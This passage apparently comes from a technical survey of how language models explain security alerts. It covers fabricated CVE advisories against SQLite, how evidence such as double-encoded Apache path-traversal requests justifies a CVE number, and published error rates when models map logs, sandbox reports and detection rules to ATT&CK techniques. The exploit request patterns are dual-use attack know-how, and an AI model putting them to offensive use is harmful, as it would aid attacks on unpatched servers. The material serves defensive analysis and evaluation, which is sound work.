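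Official vulnerability records can themselves be false, so even a correct copy of one can be wrong. In July 2026 a new GitHub account published dozens of advisories with officially issued CVE numbers, many of them for the database program SQLite. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, compared several with SQLite's source code. One described a bug in a function that didn't exist in the version concerned, and another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. Of 55 advisories from the account, 54 were fabricated. The NVD had still rated some of them critical, because nobody has to reproduce a bug before it gets a CVE number.

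Berger attributes the advisories to a language model, based partly on the output of an AI-text detector. That output is weak evidence of authorship, but the mismatches between the advisories and the code show that the flaws were invented, whoever wrote them.

According to Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch the day Berger's analysis came out. However, copies of the false descriptions remain. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296* still opens with "A flaw was found in SQLite", and the explanation that the flaw is fictitious appears only in a later field. Retrieval software that takes only the description field would give a model the false claim without the correction.

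The same episode suggests that newer models are less likely to accept fake vulnerabilities than ChatGPT was in 2024. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), relays a report that the software company SUSE ran many of the entries through Claude, which concluded that they were fabricated. This was easier than judging a number alone, because the advisories made detailed claims about public code. Nearly all of them were false, so the result doesn't show whether Claude would also have called genuine entries fabricated.

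*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) tested AI agents that search for and exploit weaknesses. One task required them to exploit CVE-2021-42013, a flaw in Apache's web server software. All the agents that missed the right number had found the exact Apache version but failed to connect it to the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the connection more reliably than DeepSeek-V3.2. This flaw is well known, and an obscure one would probably be harder to identify.

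Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 test on current models with live search. ChatGPT's failure to flag any false numbers probably doesn't carry over to models that can query the catalogue and see that an entry is missing. The failure to describe real entries probably persists in models without search, because there are so many entries to memorise. For models with search, the larger risk is basing an answer on a wrong or discredited record.

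### Which evidence justifies a number

An alert may report a "remote code execution attempt" against a company's web server without naming a vulnerability. Remote code execution means that an attacker can run commands on a machine over a network. Thousands of flaws allow this, so the alert alone doesn't justify assigning any particular vulnerability number.

Suppose the server runs Apache 2.4.50. That version contains CVE-2021-42013, which lets a request reach files outside the website's folders and, in some configurations, run a program there. It also has other flaws, so the version number alone doesn't show which one the attacker tried. The server may not be vulnerable either, since some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number.

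Attacks on CVE-2021-42013 disguise a dot by encoding it twice, so that `%%32%65` decodes to `%2e`, which decodes to a dot. A request that uses this sequence to climb through the folders to `/bin/sh`, a command shell, fits that flaw. Dots encoded only once point instead to CVE-2021-41773, an earlier flaw in Apache HTTP Server 2.4.49. Apache's first fix for that flaw was incomplete, and the remaining weakness became CVE-2021-42013. A model could easily confuse the two, and the wrong number would still refer to the right product and almost the same attack.

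A request that matches a known attack shows only what the attacker attempted. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) describes a decoy that imitated the management interface of FortiWeb, a security product for web servers. The decoy received requests whose paths matched public reports of attacks on CVE-2025-64446, although there was no real FortiWeb to attack. It also recorded browser names typical of automated scanners, but those would fit many other attacks.

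For the Apache server, the evidence supports these statements:

| Evidence | What the explanation can say |
|---|---|
| The alert's name only | No CVE number |
| Apache 2.4.50, but no record of the request | The server may be exposed to CVE-2021-42013, but no number for this attack |
| Double-encoded request, version unknown | Apparent attempt to exploit CVE-2021-42013, outcome unknown |
| Double-encoded request, Apache 2.4.58 | Apparent attempt to exploit CVE-2021-42013, which doesn't affect this version |
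| Double-encoded request, Apache 2.4.50, and a process record in which Apache starts a shell at that moment | Probable successful use of CVE-2021-42013 |

Some attacks have no correct CVE number. The CVE Program forbids issuers from assigning numbers to general-purpose malicious code, and advises against assigning them to well-documented settings that an authorised user has changed. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password and runs a command may not have exploited any software flaw, and a malicious macro like the one the FIN-14 evidence suggests does not exploit one. Flaws in a company's in-house software usually have no CVE entry, and newly discovered flaws may not have one yet. In such cases the explanation should describe the activity and leave the CVE field empty, so the required output format must allow an empty field.

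## How attack-technique labels go wrong and how the errors are counted

Almost every malicious action fits some entry in ATT&CK, so a model usually has good reason to give a technique label, whereas it can often leave a CVE field empty. Choosing the right label is harder. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the current version 20 has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, and many of them closely resemble each other.

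### Six wrong labels for one alert

The correct label for the PowerShell command on FIN-14 is T1059.001, under the Execution tactic. A model could get it wrong in these ways:

| Label in the explanation | What is wrong | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| T1059.999 | No such identifier exists | A search of the catalogue |
| T1059.001, "Windows Command Shell" | The number means PowerShell, and the name belongs to T1059.003 | Comparing the number with the name |
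| T1086, "PowerShell" | MITRE has withdrawn this number | The catalogue's record of replaced entries |
| T1059.003 | Wrong sub-technique | Sysmon event 1, which shows PowerShell |
| T1059.001, under Persistence | Right technique, wrong tactic | The tactic in the catalogue entry |
| T1547.001, "Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder" | Real technique, but the evidence doesn't show it | A search of the evidence for such a change |

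Software can find the first three errors without looking at the alert, but it can't always repair them. In the *CyberThreat-Eval* example, a model combined T1556.004 with the name "Bypass User Account Control", which belongs to a different real technique. Software that keeps only the number would record an attack on the login process of routers and switches, but the number may be the part that is wrong.

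A label that names a real technique, but the wrong one, is harder to find because someone has to compare the technique's definition with the evidence. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these errors to differences in wording between reports and technique definitions. For example, a report may say that malware writes itself to the Run registry key to survive reboots. The right technique is Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547), but its name and definition share almost no words with that sentence, so a model may choose a technique that sounds closer, such as Modify Registry.

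Many wrong labels share a tactic with a correct one. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) examined the errors of automatic labelling methods on three attacks and paired each wrong technique with the correct one whose description was most similar. The paired techniques shared a tactic in 6 of 15 cases for SolarWinds, 13 of 26 for XZ Utils and 19 of 24 for Log4j. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since a tactic such as Discovery contains dozens of techniques.

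### One technique with several goals

Choosing a tactic means judging the attacker's goal, but logs mostly record what a program did. This causes little trouble for PowerShell, whose entry lists only Execution. Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) is more ambiguous because, according to MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), attackers schedule tasks to run malicious code, to restart it whenever the machine starts, or to run it under an account with more privileges. Y-Security's *T1053 Scheduled Task/Job*, a copy of the entry, lists the matching tactics as Execution, Persistence and Privilege Escalation.

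The descriptions also mention goals that are not among the three listed tactics. Attackers have used scheduled tasks to disguise a program as the work of a trusted system process, which sounds like concealment. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), the entry for the sub-technique At, adds that attackers can use At while moving to other machines (lateral movement). A model could therefore take a goal from the description and still fail a check against the list.

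A scheduled task's settings sometimes show which tactic applies. A task that runs once, immediately, suggests Execution, while one that runs at every logon suggests Persistence. Execution, Persistence and Privilege Escalation may all apply to a task that runs at every startup under SYSTEM, the most powerful Windows account. An answer key that lists only one of them would mark two reasonable answers wrong. A scorer could accept any tactic listed for the technique, but it would then also accept Persistence for a task that ran only once.

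### A catalogue that changes twice a year

MITRE's *Version History* shows a new major version of the catalogue about every six months since 2018. A model's training text ends at a certain date, so the model has no information about later changes unless retrieval supplies it. Even a recently trained model has been trained on many older reports that use older technique numbers.

T1086 was the number for PowerShell until MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020. The security company Glexia's copy of the catalogue lists T1059.001 as the replacement. But the old number remains in use, and the *PowerShell* page on D3FEND, MITRE's companion site about defences, still presents T1086 as a technique.

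MITRE calls an entry "revoked" if another replaces it and "deprecated" if it goes out of use without a replacement, so software can automatically convert only revoked identifiers. Deprecated entries can also return, as when version 20 restored Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, a technique for mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11. A model that learned this label in 2022 would have been out of date for four years, but the label is now valid again.

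The largest recent change to ATT&CK came with version 19 on April 28, 2026. It split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). In MITRE's current list of tactics, Stealth covers hiding and appearing normal, while Defense Impairment covers breaking the tools that defenders rely on. Stealth kept Defense Evasion's number, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that rules and reports that use TA0005 still match, but the number now covers fewer behaviours.

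Suppose a model trained before the split labels disabling antivirus software as TA0005. That was correct until April 2026, but the correct number is now TA0112. A simple lookup accepts TA0005 because the number still exists. If the model also writes "Defense Evasion", the outdated name reveals the error.

The change also affects existing detection rules. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of Elastic's security software, explains how to find and relabel custom rules, because the software's menus no longer offer labels from version 18 or earlier. Answer keys also need to be relabeled. Under a key from 2025, "Stealth" will count as an error, so an error rate for tactics means little unless the model and the key use the same version.

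### Three scores for the same answer

Suppose the key for FIN-14 has two labels, T1059.001 for PowerShell and T1105 (Ingress Tool Transfer) for the downloaded program. The model answers T1059.001, T1086, T1547.001 and T1059.999. Its score depends on how the scorer treats withdrawn identifiers and sub-techniques:

| Scoring rule | Labels after conversion | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
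| Strict match | T1059.001, T1086, T1547.001, T1059.999 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Withdrawn identifiers updated | T1059.001, T1547.001, T1059.999 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Updated, then cut to parent techniques | T1059, T1547 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Updating old identifiers turns T1086 into T1059.001, which the model has already given, so the two merge. This seems fair, because the model recognised PowerShell and used an old number for it. Shortening identifiers to their parent technique removes the digits after the dot, which turns the nonexistent T1059.999 into T1059, a correct answer, and hides the fabrication. A scorer can avoid this by checking that each identifier exists before shortening it and reporting fabricated ones separately.

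Merging duplicates also changes precision. If the scorer kept them, precision would be 2/4 after updating and 3/4 at parent level. The same answer's precision can therefore range from 0.25 to 0.75. Recall is 0.50 in every row because the model never gives T1105.

*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) shows how much scores can depend on whether labels are judged at technique or sub-technique level. The study used records from the core of the operating system and measured how often the right label was among a model's first five. With the basic prompt, one small security model succeeded for 49.2% of attacks at technique level, but for only 27.8% when the exact sub-technique had to match. A prompt grounded in ATT&CK's taxonomy raised both figures by about seven points, so the gap stayed almost the same. This measure also ignores wrong guesses, so a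 model that offers five labels, one of them right, gets full credit even though its precision is 0.2.

Cheng and colleagues score only parent techniques and instruct the models not to give sub-techniques, so their results can't show whether a model confuses PowerShell with the Windows command shell. They also calculate F1 for each report before averaging, which lowers the result if a model lists too few techniques for some reports and too many for others. For example, when they asked GPT-4o for labels in a single step on their set of 150 reports, its average precision was 63.0% and its average recall was 52.8%. Those two averages would combine to an F1 of about 57%, but the published F1 is 44.2%.

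F1 can also penalise a careful explanation. In terms of counts, it is

F1 = 2 × right / (2 × right + wrong + missed),

so a wrong label costs as much as a missed one. *CTIFoundry* (2026), a system that helps AI agents answer questions about threat reports, adapts to this rule in a test where each question has one correct technique. Its instructions tell the agent to give exactly one identifier and to keep rejected candidates out of the answer altogether. If the agent gave the right technique but mentioned one alternative that it had ruled out, its F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67. An analyst might want to see that alternative, especially if the evidence barely separates the two.

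### What a published table can prove

All these scores assume that the answer key is right and complete. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) give an example of how uncertain this can be in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*. They took a 2022 report on the hacking group Lyceum, removed the table of eight ATT&CK techniques at the end, and asked GPT-4 to extract the techniques from the rest.

GPT-4 returned 11 labels, seven of them techniques and four sub-techniques. Only two matched the table, for a precision of 18%. Saha and colleagues checked the other nine by hand and found that two were valid and seven were false. One of the valid labels was T1547.001, which the report supported by describing a file written to the Startup folder for persistence. Counting those two valid labels as correct raises precision to 36%.

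The table is therefore reasonable evidence that the listed techniques occurred, but poor evidence that others didn't. It also contained no sub-techniques, so a strict comparison would reject all four of GPT-4's sub-techniques, even if they were accurate.

The table also does not prove that GPT-4 should have found the six techniques it missed. The report's writers may have seen behaviour that they listed in the table but did not describe in the text. Saha and colleagues do not say whether the remaining text supported those six labels. A fair answer key would contain only techniques that a reader could identify from the remaining text.

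ATT&CK's entry isn't independent confirmation, because it attributes the same eight techniques to Lyceum on the basis of this report. The contributor probably copied the table. ATT&CK is also missing labels elsewhere. Saha and colleagues searched 920 of the reports it cites and found 470 different technique identifiers in just 122 of them, while ATT&CK's profiles of all 152 groups contained only 451. A test that uses these profiles as its answer key would mark some correct answers wrong.

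Still, the incomplete table explains only two of GPT-4's nine mismatches. The other seven labels were false. One was T1018, Remote System Discovery, which means looking for other machines on the network. When Saha and colleagues asked for a justification, GPT-4's answer was that the report did not specifically mention this but that many backdoors do it, so the label was unsupported. This was a single report in a preliminary experiment, so the percentages don't measure GPT-4's general error rate.

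### When four models disagree

Some researchers use several models in place of an answer key written by people. In *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK*, Khanom, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied which public network-traffic datasets contain the techniques that attackers use against banks. They put the same questions to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and required at least three of the four to agree.

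The models first judged whether a sensor that only watches network traffic could detect each of 210 techniques. They did not reach consensus on 21 (10%). They split two against two on 19 of these and gave three different answers on the remaining 2. After experts decided the disputed cases, 68 techniques were classed as at least partly detectable.

The models then judged whether each of five traffic collections contained those 68 techniques directly, indirectly or not at all. For a collection of only denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic, the models split evenly on just two techniques. That collection covers so few of the techniques that "none" was the easy answer for most. For CTU-13, whose labels describe whole campaigns rather than individual actions, they split evenly on 34.

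In two other collections, the disputes typically concerned techniques that leave similar traces on a network. T1071, Application Layer Protocol, applies when an attacker controls an infected machine through an ordinary protocol, such as the HTTP used by websites. T1041, Exfiltration Over C2 Channel, applies when stolen data leaves through the same channel as the attacker's commands. Both can appear as HTTP requests to the attacker's server. A large upload might suggest theft, but if the traffic is encrypted, a sensor can't read the data that was sent. Both labels may also be correct for the same traffic.

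Khanom and colleagues used fixed rules to settle the even splits. If two models answered "direct" and two answered "none", the result became "indirect", a label no model had chosen. The rule avoids overstating coverage but can't establish what the traffic contains. Models that learned from similar text may share a mistake, so even unanimous agreement isn't proof. The study measures agreement about datasets, so its 10% figure is not an error rate for explanations of alerts.

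### How far human annotators agree

People also disagree about which label to choose when entries overlap. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* gives the example of a rootkit (software that hides an intruder) in a device's firmware. In the version of ATT&CK that Saha and colleagues studied, three entries could apply: two named Rootkit, in separate parts of the catalogue, and one named System Firmware. *SynthCTI* (2025) cites earlier research in which analysts assigned different techniques to the same description, and notes a possible overlap between attacks through removable media and Hardware Additions (T1200).

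*AnnoCTR* (2024), a collection of labelled threat reports, has the lowest published agreement on technique labels. When two annotators listed the techniques in the same documents, their lists matched with an average F1 of 54%. One expert labelled the whole collection, so a second person with different but defensible judgements could score only slightly above 50% against those labels. A model's score of 54% would therefore be hard to interpret.

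Other studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The correction for chance can be large. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged whether 147 existing ATT&CK labels were supported, partially supported or unsupported. They agreed on 132, or 90%. But both marked most labels as supported, so chance alone would produce about 67% agreement, and kappa is about 0.69. The paper reports 0.67 because it uses a weighted kappa, which gives more weight to larger disagreements.

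After discussing their differences, the researchers dropped nine labels and changed 25, which is 23% of the total. People had assigned all of these labels by hand with the reports in front of them. The exercise mainly tested labels already in the dataset, so it gives little indication of how many techniques were missing.

Annotators still disagree when sub-techniques are left out. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), annotators labelled individual sentences with parent techniques only. Their mean kappa was 0.68 across 114 techniques, and 49 techniques fell below the study's quality threshold of 0.7. Cheng and colleagues report 0.76 for their set of complete reports, also at parent level. For *CTI-HAL* (2025), two annotators reached 0.70 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, across reports about one Russian hacking group.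 On one of those reports, one annotator made 22 annotations and the other made 19. These values come from different tasks, so the small differences between them don't show which answer key is best.

Some keys contain mistakes as well as debatable choices. Cheng and colleagues found many unsupported and missing labels in TRAM, which they call the most widely used benchmark for this task, and had experts relabel it without seeing any model's answers. Other keys list few techniques. *TechniqueRAG* (2025) acknowledges that many examples in its data have only one. The two-label key for FIN-14 is also debatable, because the Base64 command could justify a third label, Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027). A model that added T1027 would lose precision under the current key.

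## Measured error rates in tactic and technique mapping

A written threat report often describes what the attacker did, so a model can label it by matching that description to the description of a tactic or technique. A sandbox report or system log records only events, such as a program writing a file, and the model has to infer what the attacker was doing. Raw records should therefore be harder to label, but published scores can't confirm this because most tests on written reports used much older models than the tests on raw records.

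### Sandbox reports

In *A SoK for SoCs*, the three models that picked out indicators also had to name the ATT&CK techniques shown in the same 45 sandbox reports. They had no list to choose from, and a label again needed two matching answers out of three. The analysts' answer key contained 254 technique labels, or between five and six per report on average. For comparison, the researchers ran Sigma, an open library of detection rules that each list the techniques they detect.

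| Approach | Labels given | Not in the key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma rules | 197 | 160 (81%) | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 388 | 161 (41%) | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 303 | 102 (34%) | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GLM 5.2 | 260 | 74 (28%) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The models have almost the same F1 but make different errors. Claude Opus 4.8 found 89% of the labelled techniques but also gave between three and four labels per report that were not in the answer key. GLM 5.2 gave a third fewer labels, and a larger share of them were correct, but it missed over a quarter of the techniques. Claude's longer list is better only if missing a technique does more than about twice as much harm as giving a wrong one.

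Some labels outside the key may be valid, but two analysts agreed on this key, so it is probably more complete than the table at the end of a published report. However, the matching requirement filters out one-off labels, and the study excluded sandbox reports larger than 700 KB. A SOC that asks only once, about reports of any size, may well get a higher share of labels outside the key than these percentages.

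Sigma's rule library covers 61 of the 62 different techniques in the key, so missing rules don't explain its low score. Almost half of the applicable rules look for suspicious program launches and command lines, and malware that calls the operating system directly produces few of either. The researchers also had to convert the sandbox reports into the Windows event format that Sigma uses, and some matches may have been lost in the conversion. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well Sigma labels the logs it was designed for.

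F1 fell only to 0.66–0.67 when a label had to match the exact sub-technique. A model that named the right parent technique usually named the right sub-technique too, so mistakes like confusing PowerShell with the Windows command shell explain few of the errors.

Most of the errors concern whether a technique occurred at all. For ten techniques, every model omitted the label from some reports where the analysts had applied it and added it to others where they hadn't. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the techniques but have difficulty determining whether the evidence in a particular report supports them. This seems right, because a model that hadn't learned a technique would rarely add its label. Inconsistent labelling by the analysts could produce the same pattern, but this is less likely to explain all ten cases because the analysts worked independently and discussed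 their work.

Masquerading (T1036) is the clearest example of a technique the models missed. It means making something malicious look legitimate, for instance by giving a program the name of a Windows component. The analysts labelled it in 21 reports, and all three models missed it. Claude can't have missed it in all 21, because it missed only 27 labels in total and at least nine other techniques account for some of those. Masquerading is probably hard to recognise because the record shows a familiar file name, and the model has to detect that the real file belongs in a different folder.

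*Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) found the same weakness in tests on malicious program files. Two baseline methods reached F1 scores of 40% and 36% on Masquerading, although both scored 100% on Command and Scripting Interpreter. The paper's own agent, TTPDetect, reached 87% on Masquerading, so automatic analysis can detect the technique. The percentages are consistent with a dozen labelled cases, and if so, a single case changes recall by eight points. TTPDetect also over-reported some techniques. It found every case of Boot or Logon Autostart Execution, the technique a model might wrongly add on FIN-14, but 37.5% of its reports of that technique were wrong.

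### System logs

Records from an operating system's kernel contain even less interpretation than a sandbox report. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* tested models on such records from 347 Linux attacks in Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small attack simulations. Each simulation carries out one technique, which serves as the correct label. The tool that runs the simulations can put the technique number in the command, so the researchers masked it.

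An average attack produced more than 62,000 log lines. Software reduced them to a graph of which process started which, and with what command, and a model then ranked up to five labels for the attack. The researchers tested seven open-weight models on their own machines, because such logs can contain passwords and reveal which defences failed. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5 to see how much accuracy they lost by using only local models.

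The main score is the share of attacks for which the right label was among the five. For four of the local models it was as follows, with the technique-level figure first and the exact sub-technique second:

| Model | Basic prompt | With all technique numbers and names | With retrieved ATT&CK entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.6% / 33.3% | 64.6% / 43.7% | 66.6% / 46.3% |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 49.2% / 27.8% | 56.3% / 34.3% | 51.0% / 34.7% |
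| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.3% / 13.6% | 40.5% / 22.0% | 38.4% / 16.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B (distilled) | 30.0% / 4.2% | 38.0% / 9.4% | 37.2% / 12.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did far better, scoring 90.9% for techniques and 74.8% for sub-techniques. Among the local models, Foundation-Sec, which had extra training on security text, beat a Llama model almost nine times as large.

An explanation of an alert usually commits to one label for each behaviour, so the accuracy of the first guess matters more than that of all five. The study doesn't give it directly, but its other scores set limits. The mean reciprocal rank gives an attack 1 point if the right label comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, and nothing if the label is missing. For gpt-oss-120b with retrieval, this average was about 0.51. If *a* is the share of attacks for which the first label was right, *a* can't exceed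 0.51. Every other hit earned at most half a point, so

*a* + (0.666 − *a*)/2 ≥ 0.51,

which means that *a* is at least 0.35. The best local model's first label was therefore right for somewhere between 35% and 51% of the attacks.

All the tested models produced technique numbers that did not match the accompanying names. Adding the full list of numbers and names to the prompt to address these mismatches raised the score by an average of 6.4 points for techniques and 7.7 for sub-techniques. Some of the original errors were therefore incorrectly recalled numbers, but most of the failures remained even with the list. Retrieved descriptions produced similar gains of 5.5 and 8.0 points. They brought no measurable gain for Claude Sonnet 5, which suggests that the model could already supply this information.

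More than half of the attacks, 181 of the 347, failed because a program was missing or the account lacked the necessary privileges. This happens in real intrusions too, and a SOC still has to explain the resulting alerts. At technique level, the local models scored on average only 4.2 points lower on failed attacks than on successful ones, and in 7 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt they scored higher. For exact sub-techniques, they scored lower on failed attacks in all 21 combinations, by an average of 11.3 points. The largest drop was for gpt-oss-120b with retrieval, from 60.4% on successful attacks to 31.1% on failed ones.

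The researchers suggest that the first few commands already reveal an attacker's general method, while the exact variant becomes clear only later. Part of the gap may also arise because the failed and successful attacks were different simulations, and the failed ones may involve sub-techniques that are harder to tell apart. A correct label doesn't show that the attack worked, so the explanation still has to cover whether the technique succeeded.

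The study also tested gpt-oss-120b on the raw logs. In 57% of cases, the logs exceeded the model's input limit of 32,000 tokens and it gave no answer. When the logs fit, its five guesses included the right technique 38% of the time. They therefore included the right technique for 16% of all attacks, compared with 67% for the graph. A higher limit would avoid many of the empty answers, but the 38% accuracy on logs that fit suggests that long, repetitive logs also make the attack harder to recognise.

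Even the better scores come from favourable conditions. The models received only data from the period of the attack, and every case contained one technique to find. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a model would invent a technique when given a day of ordinary activity. The simulations are also public, so the models' training data may include the same commands and their labels.

### Alerts and detection rules

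Alerts often inherit their technique labels from the detection rule that fired, so one mislabelled rule can put the wrong label on thousands of alerts. *Labeling Network Intrusion Detection System (NIDS) Rules with MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Daniel, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) compares the labels that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave 973 Snort rules with the output of three classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers consistently had higher precision, recall and F1, although they had themselves been generated by language models.

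These results are historical, since the paper dates from January 2025 and used models from 2024. The classifiers learned from rules in the same collection used for the test and could pick up its annotators' habits, while the language models had to rely on general knowledge. That advantage might not last outside the test. Unlike the classifiers, the language models could justify each label.

Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)*, show that how a large language model compares with a smaller classifier depends on how much information the large model is given about the rule. They used 360 rules for Splunk, software that stores and searches an organisation's logs. They counted a label as correct only if it matched the exact technique or sub-technique, and averaged precision and recall over the rules. GPT-4 Turbo, also now outdated, had a precision of 0.31 and a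 recall of 0.46 when given only the rule. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.68.

Wudali and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo in a multi-step pipeline. The software extracted file names and other indicators from the rule, searched the web for them, and wrote a plain description of what the rule detects. It then proposed techniques that fitted the description and discarded those with low confidence scores. Precision rose to 0.52 and recall to 0.75, both above the BERT classifier's. The web search accounted for most of the gain in recall, which was 0.54 with a description but no search results.

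One rule mentions a program called `soaphound.exe`. The name means little on its own, but a search shows that the program collects information about a company's accounts and computers. Another rule is meant to detect an attack through Outlook, but a reader can't tell that without knowing the CVE number behind it. In such cases the model lacks evidence that better reasoning about the rule alone wouldn't supply.

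The size of the improvement is uncertain because Splunk publishes its rules with their technique labels. The researchers chose rules created or modified after the models' training data ended, but a live web search could still have found the labels. A modified rule may also be much older than its last change, so an earlier version could have been in the training data.

One of the published results is also inconsistent with the paper's definitions. With a limit of one label per rule, the paper reports an average precision of 0.29 and an average recall of 0.45. A correct label gives a rule a precision of 1 and a recall of at most 1, and a wrong label gives it 0 for both, so average recall can't be higher than average precision.

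In a more recent test, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 26 models, 19 of them open-weight, on CTI-REALM, a benchmark in which models write the rules themselves. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent reads threat reports, searches stored logs and writes a detection, including a Sigma rule. The benchmark's own technique score counts a correct identifier anywhere in the agent's output, even in its reasoning, and doesn't penalise wrong ones. Garg and colleagues instead scored the techniques the agent tagged in its final Sigma rule.

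Three language models each judged three times whether a tag matched a technique in the key. A tag could match even if its number differed. The models ignored tags they judged valid but that were missing from the key. About one rule in eight had no tags and scored zero.

| Model | Weights | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Open | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | Open | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
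| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Open | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Open | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best open-weight models label at least as well as the closed ones here, but the weakest almost never produce a correct tag. Like Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 finds more of the techniques in the sandbox reports than most models do, but it also adds more wrong ones.

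The precision figures overstate the share of wrong tags, because a rule without tags lowers the average as much as one whose tags are all wrong. Agents are not asked for technique labels, so some may have scored low because they left them out. The judges' majority verdicts agreed on 89% of tags, so the ranking could change slightly. One judge, Gemma-4-31B, had an F1 of only 0.30 itself, but checking a tag against a key should be easier than choosing a tag.

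### Written reports

Most of the scores for written reports come from older models. *Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports* (Nguyen, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Llama 2, a model from 2023, on six reports of under 500 words each. The average F1 was between 0.12 and 0.27, and the smallest version scored highest. The largest version gave 75 technique labels, 63 of them wrong, and found 12 of the 46 techniques in the answer key.

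Some of those 63 labels may have been valid. The key included only techniques from a list of the 50 most common, to match how a classifier in the same study was trained, so a correct label for a rarer technique probably counted as an error. But the scoring was lenient in accepting a label if either its number or its name was right. One report contained 24 of the 46 techniques, and the largest model found only two of them.

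*Beyond Single Reports* used more material and a somewhat newer model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. It covered 90 reports about the SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j attacks. The researchers left out reports that contained technique numbers, ran 29 labelling methods on each remaining report, and combined each method's labels for the same attack. Eight of the methods used Llama, with different prompts, retrieval and training. Their median F1 was 60%, with a precision of 72% and a recall of 57%.

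On earlier collections of single reports, the same eight methods had a median F1 of 48%. The paper attributes the improvement to combining several reports, since one may describe what another leaves out. But the two figures come from different reports about different attacks, which may explain part of the difference. For trained classifiers, F1 instead fell from 59% to 42%. They had been trained mainly on a separate collection, AnnoCTR, which suggests that a classifier can lose its advantage on text unlike its training examples.

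Close resemblance between techniques explains only some of the wrong labels. For one of the best Llama methods, between 12.5% and 33% of the wrong labels, depending on the attack, had descriptions very similar to that of a correct technique. One such pair is Develop Capabilities and Obtain Capabilities, which differ in whether attackers build their tools or acquire them. All eight Llama methods wrongly reported Exploit Public-Facing Application, a common technique that a model might assign to almost any large intrusion.

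Wrong labels matter because organisations use technique labels to choose security measures, or controls. If a model wrongly adds Phishing to an attack, a company may spend money on e-mail filtering that would not have stopped the attack. *Beyond Single Reports* links techniques to 73 controls in a framework for securing software supply chains, and calls a control unnecessary if only wrong labels led to its selection.

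Its published results count missed controls but not unnecessary ones. The best prompt with retrieval missed 8 of the 35 controls needed for the SolarWinds techniques, 8 of 32 for XZ Utils and 11 of 38 for Log4j. The paper describes the SolarWinds result as 77.1% coverage (27 of 35). A method that recommended all 73 controls would reach 100% by that measure, even though 38 of them would be unnecessary for SolarWinds.

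Readers also can't work out the number of unnecessary controls from the number of wrong techniques, because several wrong techniques may lead to the same control, and a correct technique may already require that control. The study therefore doesn't measure how much wrong labels harm a company that acts on them.

### Which scores can be compared

The main results differ in their inputs, models and scoring rules:

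| Study | What the model reads | Cases | Models | What counts as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A SoK for SoCs* | Sandbox reports | 45 | Three from 2026 | Technique in the key | F1 0.71–0.72 |
| *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&amp;CK* | Graphs of Linux activity | 347 | Seven local models; Claude Sonnet 5 | Technique among five guesses | 37–67% with retrieval; 91% |
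| Garg and colleagues | Threat reports and log searches | 50 | 26 current models | Judges match a rule's tag to the key | F1 0.06–0.79 |
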